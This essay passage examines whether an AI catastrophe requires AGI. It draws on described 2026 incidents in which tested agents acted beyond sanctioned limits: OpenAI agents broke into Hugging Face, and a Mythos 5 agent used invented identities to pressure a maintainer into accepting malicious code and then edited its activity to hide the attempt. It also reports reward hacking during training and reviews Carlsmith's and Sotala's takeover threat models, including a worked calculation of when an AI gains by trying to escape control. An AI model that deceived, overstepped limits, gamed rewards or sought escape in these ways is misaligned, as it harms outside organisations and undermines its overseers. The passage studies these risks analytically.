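By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations. Neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. An automatic check removed the malicious software after about an hour. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic had since found a fourth case.

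Mythos 5 clearly pursued instrumental subgoals during its run. It needed an account to publish the software, and it decided that this required a phone number. It then tried several ways to get money for a number, but all of them failed. Like the chess robot in Omohundro's argument, Mythos 5 sought resources as a means to its goal, though only enough to finish one exercise.

### The software maintainer who refused

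In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that each agent had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so they did not have to escape from anything.

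The most serious actions came from an agent running Mythos 5, which tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

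The maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no harm outside the tests, but it said that in several cases the attempts nearly succeeded and stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

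Mythos 5 combined planning, persuasion and a goal without being AGI. The four premises leave open whether any single system could do that. The agent worked out whose approval it needed, invented supporters to influence that person, and adjusted its plan when it met resistance. Nobody suggested that it deceive a maintainer, whereas researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help in the TaskRabbit test.

But the agent failed to persuade the maintainer. It needed that particular person's agreement, and part of a maintainer's job is to be suspicious of strangers' code. One refusal doesn't show how often such attempts would fail, since a method that works nine times out of ten can still fail on the first try.

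AISI describes its evidence as mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with a real person. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, the case is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive people, but the danger to the project's users would have been the same.

### How common such incidents are

Newer, much less detailed reports suggest that these were not isolated events. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

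On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 cases in which agents it was testing escaped its control, but had made only 27 of them public. Not all of the 80 cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In one case, on 20 September, an agent left its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

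OpenAI rejected the claim that it systematically neglects safety. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that all large developers face such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. This may be a fair defence, but it also implies that better management at one company would not solve the problem.

### Dangerous goals or badly run tests

Anthropic regards its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions. It found no model pursuing a goal of its own. Its staff had told the models to attack and wrongly told them nothing was real. On this reading, the incidents show that people ran tests badly and provide little evidence that the models are dangerous.

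A good deal of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved problem was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. In new tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

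Some models went much further than others, and bad engineering does not explain the difference. Anthropic's three models faced different situations, so comparing them proves little. AISI's tests allow a better comparison because all the models worked on the same two challenges. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

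OpenAI's review of its training records is stronger evidence that the tests were not the whole problem. During training, models had sometimes earned rewards for copying hidden answers or for using parts of the computer system outside the task. This behaviour became more common over the training runs that contributed to the internal research model. The model already had these habits when the impossible problems gave it a reason to use them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

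The two readings mostly explain different parts of what happened. Poor engineering let the agents reach outsiders, and they attacked because they were persistently pursuing a goal. If OpenAI had run Stockfish in the same faulty environment, it would have kept playing chess. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, whereas an employee with an impossible assignment would normally tell the boss.

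The agents' goal was to pass a test, so "dangerous goals" is still a misleading description. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This supports the argument that an ordinary goal can lead to harm, but not the idea that the agents wanted power or revenge.

The agents also didn't put their own survival first. Some took part in experiments that they expected to end their runs, because the results would help the others. After Hugging Face locked them out, at least two seem to have assumed there was a temporary fault and decided to wait. This fits LeCun's view of self-preservation, but an agent that accepts its own shutdown can still damage a network before it is shut down.

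The engineering explanation is less reassuring because such mistakes are not rare. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have more experience testing dangerous AI abilities than almost anyone, yet all three gave agents a way to reach outsiders in the same year. However, all three had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

### Why the cases favour the broad-system conclusion

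All the agents in these incidents ran on broad systems. They read research papers, wrote software, searched the web, divided up work and wrote messages to strangers. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence that AGI is unnecessary than that a narrow system would be enough. A specialised hacking program might have managed parts of the Hugging Face break-in, but it could not have inferred from a paper how a test might be scored, or invented several people to pressure a maintainer.

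The first of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, so anyone who argues that the models were already AGI would have to date AGI's arrival earlier than Brockman and Huang did. GPT-6 Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the internal research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with training that emphasised persistence and collaboration.

The incidents give less support to the tool conclusion, because nobody asked the agents to harm the organisations they attacked. They do show what criminals might do with similar agents, as OpenAI warns in its report. A criminal would assign the agent to attack a real company, so the agent would not have to misunderstand its task to cause harm.

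### How much damage the agents did

The damage counts as "local" on the scale of harm used for premise 4. It consisted of stolen code and credentials, some exposed data, malicious software on 15 systems and a lot of cleanup work. None of the published accounts reports a death or a vast financial loss. The incidents therefore show that broad systems pursuing assigned goals can harm outsiders, but not that they can cause the large harm premise 4 describes.

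Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He made this forecast in an essay arguing for slower AI development, and put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. Investigators and the companies traced the outages that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November to ordinary technical faults, though some people had suspected AI.

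The agents' goal also limited the harm at Hugging Face. They were looking for information about a scoring program, and the coordinator that had given out hundreds of assignments seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when it produced nothing useful for the task. Agents with the same skills but a goal that required disrupting Hugging Face would have had a reason to continue.

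## Which abilities a catastrophe would require

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did only local harm. Premise 4 is hardest to defend when the harm is catastrophic, meaning civilisation-wide or irreversible. People would fight a catastrophe as soon as they noticed it, so a system could cause one only by finishing the damage before they reacted or by overcoming their resistance. Neither obviously requires skill at every cognitive task, but both are much harder than anything an agent did in 2026.

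### Carlsmith's three conditions

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed three conditions that would make an AI system's pursuit of power a possible threat to all of humanity:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion.
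- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over people and the real world would lead to.

A strategically aware system could predict what would happen if it resisted being shut down, roughly as accurately as a person could. It would also have to use that knowledge in its plans. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify if the plan serves none of the chatbot's own objectives.

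Carlsmith avoids the term AGI partly because people use it for too many things, including human-level performance, a human-like ability to learn, and just "the big AI thing". He also thinks the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. But his main reason is that he doesn't think a system has to be AGI to be a threat. He deliberately sets a low bar for capability, and he concedes that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He knows of no level of capability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

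Carlsmith's condition about advanced capability covers only some tasks, so a system could meet it and still be unable to drive a car or remember last week's conversation. Strategic awareness requires more breadth, because a system that wants to stay switched on despite opposition has to know something about electricity, passwords, courts, money and the people who control them. It can know about these things without being skilled at all of them. The conditions therefore describe a system with broad understanding and superhuman skill at a few powerful tasks, which fits the broad-system conclusion and rules out anything as narrow as a chess program.

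### How four systems measure up

Carlsmith classed the game-playing programs AlphaZero and AlphaGo as agentic planners and noted that AlphaGo's models don't extend beyond the Go board. The table applies his definitions to a chess program and three other systems, two of which appeared after he wrote.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No, since chess skill brings little power | Yes | No |
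| AlphaFold | Partly, since it is superhuman at one step in biological research | No | No |
| Cicero | No, since it was good at a board game and mediocre at persuasion | Yes | No |
| Agent running Claude Mythos 5 | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The "no" for strategic awareness understates Cicero's abilities. Its planning took into account that an ally's support helps to win territory. But it could represent power only on the board game's map of Europe, so, like Stockfish, it could not plan to avoid being switched off.

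The Mythos 5 agents are harder to judge because they broke into real organisations, but nobody has shown that they outperform the best human hackers. AI systems can beat debate champions in short text chats, yet a Mythos 5 agent failed to persuade one suspicious software maintainer. The same agent edited its earlier activity after someone publicly challenged its code, which suggests that it could predict how people would react if they noticed that activity. OpenAI's agents used such knowledge less consistently, since at least two of those that Hugging Face locked out seem to have mistaken the lockout for a temporary fault.

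Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted a stricter definition of planning, under which a planner must be able to improve a decision by spending more time on it. AlphaGo can do this when it uses its search, but without it, AlphaGo plays whatever move its training has made most likely. Carlsmith replied that a neural network might run something like simulations internally, without a separate search. The dispute matters for deciding what happens inside a network, but much less for agents that write out a plan, try it and revise it when it fails.

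None of the four clearly meets all three conditions. Only the Mythos 5 agent meets each of them at least partly, so a better system of the same kind might meet them fully.

### From three conditions to a probability

Carlsmith then estimated the risk that systems meeting his conditions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

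| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
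| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column shows how much the scale of harm matters. On Carlsmith's figures, AI systems were almost three times as likely to cause a trillion dollars of damage as an existential catastrophe. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so it counts as large harm. Carlsmith saw "a very big difference" between damage on that scale and the loss of human control, because people would have had strong warnings and good reason to respond.

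In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah got 3% with his own numbers, then adjusted it to about 4%. Garfinkel's numbers multiplied to only 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent.

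Garfinkel's surprise illustrates a weakness in the method. Multiplying the probabilities of six moderately doubtful premises always gives a small number, even if the person multiplying them would have given a larger one when asked directly. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's breakdown of the risk may bias people towards low estimates, because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe rather than on reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety took six successes with a 90% chance each, the chance of reaching it would be only 53%. Carlsmith also notes that his figure excludes some routes to catastrophe, including systems that seek power without meeting all three of his conditions.

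His 5% estimate is not evidence that AGI is unnecessary. The 65% estimate for building such systems is based partly on forecasts of much stronger milestones, such as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone could accept all six numbers and still expect these systems to be AGI.

### A few crucial capabilities

Before Carlsmith, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala had argued against the assumption that only a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly everything, could take over the world. People worry about superintelligence because it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires. Sotala considered a system with only those abilities. He called them "crucial capabilities" and focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he thought there were probably more.

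How skilled a system would have to be at these depends on the defences it faces. Hacking skills that could shut down hospitals in one country might do little in another where administrators install updates promptly. Sotala also noted that human-level intelligence is enough to cause enormous destruction from the right position, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal can start a world war.

Sotala separated two levels of advantage. A "decisive" advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete world domination. A "major" advantage is enough to endanger human society, which for Sotala includes killing ten million people or more. A system might act with only a major advantage if waiting were worse. Suppose its attempt to escape human control has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance in a year, but a rival AI system has a 90% chance of acting first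 within that year and ruining the plan. Waiting gives it a 5% chance of success, so it should act today. It will probably fail, but a failed attempt might still kill a great many people.

Sotala calls his hypothetical system a "dumb" AGI. His argument shows that a catastrophe might not require superintelligence, but leaves open whether it requires AGI.

### Whether loss of control depends on generality

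Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks companies can build very powerful tools that people can govern, as long as no tool combines all three. AlphaFold, for instance, is superb at its task but has no autonomy and almost no generality. He proposes strict liability for developers who combine the three, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

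Aguirre defines full AGI as a system with all three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system could rank high in all three without reaching that level, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack arguably did. They worked for days without instructions and could read a research paper, write attack software and organise one another. His view therefore counts against the narrow-system conclusion but not the broad-system one.

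Transformer goes further and says that loss of control requires AGI, though it gives no argument for this. The best argument is that people can resist in many ways, such as cutting the power, freezing bank accounts, changing passwords, arresting accomplices or building new defences, and a system with a serious weakness would eventually meet a response it couldn't handle.

Carlsmith lists a wide range of abilities that a power-seeking system might need, including hiding itself, impersonating people, breaking into computers or renting them, getting money, and persuading or paying humans to do physical work. He stresses that outperforming the best individual isn't the same as outperforming the best organisations, which will have AI systems of their own. But the list also suggests that a system could make up for many weaknesses by hiring people, such as a driver or a lawyer who thinks the client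 is an ordinary company.

Transformer is probably right that a system would need a wide range of abilities to stay out of human control for long, but wrong to equate that range with AGI. A system that can hire people to make up for its weaknesses only has to understand those weaknesses well enough to know what to ask for. This argument is plausible but unproven, since no system has come close to resisting a determined effort to stop it.

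A system that did irreversible damage in a day wouldn't have to survive the response, so it would need fewer abilities than long-term resistance requires. But one of those abilities would have to be extremely destructive, and the system would have to prepare without anybody noticing. Most such scenarios involve weapons that take materials, laboratories and skilled people to make, so preparing would involve many of the same tasks that make long-term resistance difficult. In Transformer's bioweapon and dirty-bomb examples, people build the weapon with a model's help, so the model needs fewer abilities, but the harm is misuse by people.

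### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) deny that power follows from capability, the assumption behind all these lists of abilities. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay about the dispute, people who fear superintelligence expect more capable systems to become more powerful almost inevitably, so they look for ways to keep control of powerful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think safety depends mostly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

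According to a summary of the paper, *AI as Normal Technology* attributes human power to tools, not raw intelligence. It also lists many kinds of control that work regardless of a system's goals, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting a system's access to what its task requires. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that the paper predicts controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

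Carlsmith accepts part of this. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He also says that gaining power would be difficult even for a very capable system that seeks it.

The incidents of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions matter, but they also show that institutions can fail. OpenAI had a warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face and still failed to stop them. Hacking and persuasion can also turn capability into power, because rules that limit a system's access depend on the software that enforces them and the staff who can grant exceptions.

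Their argument is not entirely reassuring, because if power comes mainly from position, a system with modest abilities could cause a catastrophe once people had put it in a powerful position. Sotala describes a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so no employee dares to overrule it. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes how competition pushes people in the same direction. A chief executive whose rivals decide faster with AI must rely on it too, until the human's only job is to approve its proposals. Such a system would not have to escape or hack anything, but its advice would have to be good enough to earn that trust.

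### What Bengio's formula assumes

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on defences also matters for the calculation in Bengio's FAQ, which multiplies the chance of affordable superhuman AI by the chance that somebody gives it a dangerous goal and the chance that defences fail. (P<sub>B</sub> is the chance of a deliberately catastrophic instruction, and P<sub>C</sub> the chance of one that makes the system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.) Suppose P<sub>A</sub> is 0.5, P<sub>B</sub> is 0.5, P<sub>C</sub> is 0.3 and P<sub>D</sub>, the chance that defences hold, is 0.8. The risk is then

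0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) × 0.2 = 0.065,

or 6.5%. These values are only examples, but they make it easy to see which assumptions matter.

| Chance that defences hold | Risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.3% |
| 80% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

The formula treats malicious instructions and misaligned ones as independent, which they may not be. Lax rules would probably lead to more of both. If misaligned instructions occurred only where malicious ones did too, the chance of at least one would fall from 0.65 to 0.5 and the risk to 5%. If the two never occurred together, the chance would rise to 0.8 and the risk to 8%. This range is much smaller than the one in the table, so the independence assumption matters less than how well the defences work.

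The 80% figure for defences has to cover every attempt over the period, so the chance of stopping each attempt must be higher. If there were 100 separate attempts, defences would need about a 99.8% chance of stopping each one to have an 80% chance of stopping them all. With a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, they would have only a 37% chance of stopping all 100.

Bengio remarks that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. This is right if everyone with access is equally and independently likely to misuse the system or set it up badly. In that case, the 0.65 would fall to about 0.001, and the overall risk to about one in 9,500. But people with access are not all alike. The agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which would surely keep their access under any such restriction.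 Limiting access would therefore do more to prevent crimes than to prevent accidents at the organisations that build and test the most capable systems.

The calculation can't show whether AGI is necessary, because it begins with AI that is superhuman at a vast array of tasks. Applying it to a less general system would mean replacing P<sub>A</sub> with the chance of building one that has the crucial capabilities. That chance is probably higher, since less would have to go right for the developers, but defences would probably also work better against such a system.

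### Joining narrow systems together

One could still defend the narrow-system conclusion by supposing that several narrow systems are joined into one. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services, with no need for a single general agent. He presented this as safer than building such an agent. But if services can replace a general agent for useful work, they might also replace one for harmful work.

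Carlsmith allows that a system meeting his conditions can consist of many smaller systems, and that it may plan even if none of them does. The philosopher Christian List makes a similar claim about human groups. He counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company can meet this test through its records, targets and staff, so a group of computer programs presumably could too.

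A fraud operation could consist of four programs and a fixed script. The programs would find victims, write messages, imitate voices and move money, and the script would pass each case from one program to the next. This could do a great deal of harm, but the script would have no instruction for what to do if a bank froze the account and asked for a document that none of the programs could produce. To get past the bank, the operation would need a component that can recognise an unfamiliar problem, work out what kind of help would solve it and find that help.

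A component that can do this for banks, police forces and internet companies needs broad understanding, so joining narrow systems doesn't remove the need for generality. It moves most of the generality into whatever coordinates them. The whole would also count as general under a definition that looks at what a system can do, just as a hospital can treat a wide range of illnesses even if every doctor in it is a specialist. (In practice the program that writes the messages would probably be a language model, and therefore broad already.)

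Systems that join several AI services are still a problem for safety testing, because each service may look safe when tested separately. Aguirre wants people to combine AI tools into larger systems under human oversight. If he is right about where the danger lies, a developer who replaced the human overseer with a general coordinating program would create the dangerous combination from parts that had each passed as safe.

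### When people supply the planning

The planning and strategic awareness could also come from people. One response to Carlsmith adapts Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that turns everything, including human beings, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. In the new version, the system is superb at carrying out tasks but has no strategy. A person works out the plan step by step, guides the system at critical moments and hides what it is doing. Everyone else might permanently lose power to that person, which on this view would be as much of an existential catastrophe as losing it to a machine.

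The closest real example is Stuxnet, malware that the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet was sophisticated, but it had no goals of its own, and people did the years of planning and intelligence work behind it.

A defender of Carlsmith could object that the example changes nothing, because the person and the system together meet all three of his conditions. But relying on a person makes the scenario easier to stop than one in which the agents direct themselves, though it might become possible sooner. Police can investigate and arrest a person, and communication between the person and the system leaves traces. One person can also direct only a limited number of systems. If each operator could supervise ten agents, an operation with 700 agents, about as many as joined the Hugging Face attack, would need 70 operators, any of whom might make a mistake or go to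 the police.

This is misuse, so it supports only the tool conclusion, though at a catastrophic scale if the system is capable enough.

Human involvement does not always mean misuse, however. In Sotala's example of the trusted adviser, a company that wants only to succeed follows an AI's plan, taking increasingly questionable steps until the company is too powerful for society to stop. Nobody gave the AI a harmful goal, so this is closer to loss of control, even though humans approve every step. The AI would need to be excellent at strategy and persuasive enough to keep its influence, but the company's employees could do everything else.

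### Whether the claim is only about words

The strongest objection to the broad-system conclusion is that it may be true only because of how people define AGI. Most people would call a system AGI if it had spent a year evading every government, earning money, recruiting helpers and repairing its own mistakes, even if it couldn't drive a car. If any system able to defeat human resistance would count as AGI, then the claim that "it doesn't have to be AGI" is false in the cases that matter most. The claim would hold in those cases only under a very strict definition of AGI.

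The objection is partly right. A broad system that caused a catastrophe would be AGI on the grid by Morris and colleagues, which counts even the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. It might not be AGI on the ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The same event could therefore confirm the claim under the first definition and refute it under the second.

But once someone has fixed a definition of AGI, whether the claim is true is a factual question. Suppose a system scores 90 on that ten-part test because it can't store long-term memories. Whether it could evade capture for a year doesn't depend on whether we call it AGI, and the answer isn't obvious. The lack of long-term memory might ruin any long plan, or the system might manage by keeping notes, much as the agents in the Hugging Face attack shared what they knew by exchanging messages.

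The objection also gives little support to the people most likely to raise it, who say that worries about catastrophe can wait because no AGI exists yet. If they define AGI loosely, it has existed since 2023, so they no longer have that reason to wait. If they define it strictly, a dangerous system might arrive before AGI does. They could instead define AGI as any system able to defeat human resistance, which would make it true that only AGI could escape human control. But then nobody could use the arrival of AGI as a warning, because the only sure way to learn that a system qualified would be to see it defeat human resistance.

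According to Transformer, Helen Toner suggests replacing forecasts of AGI with forecasts of when things will "get crazy". This shifts attention from the label to the effects, but it is too vague for a developer to know what to test. Carlsmith's conditions are more useful because people can test for them separately, by measuring whether a system outperforms the best hackers, adjusts its plans when somebody intervenes, and acts on information about its own off switch.

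This reply doesn't prove that a system short of strict AGI could cause a catastrophe. Human resistance may be so varied that only a system with every ability on a strict list could overcome it. AGI and the danger would then arrive together, but that would still be a poor reason to wait for AGI before preparing.
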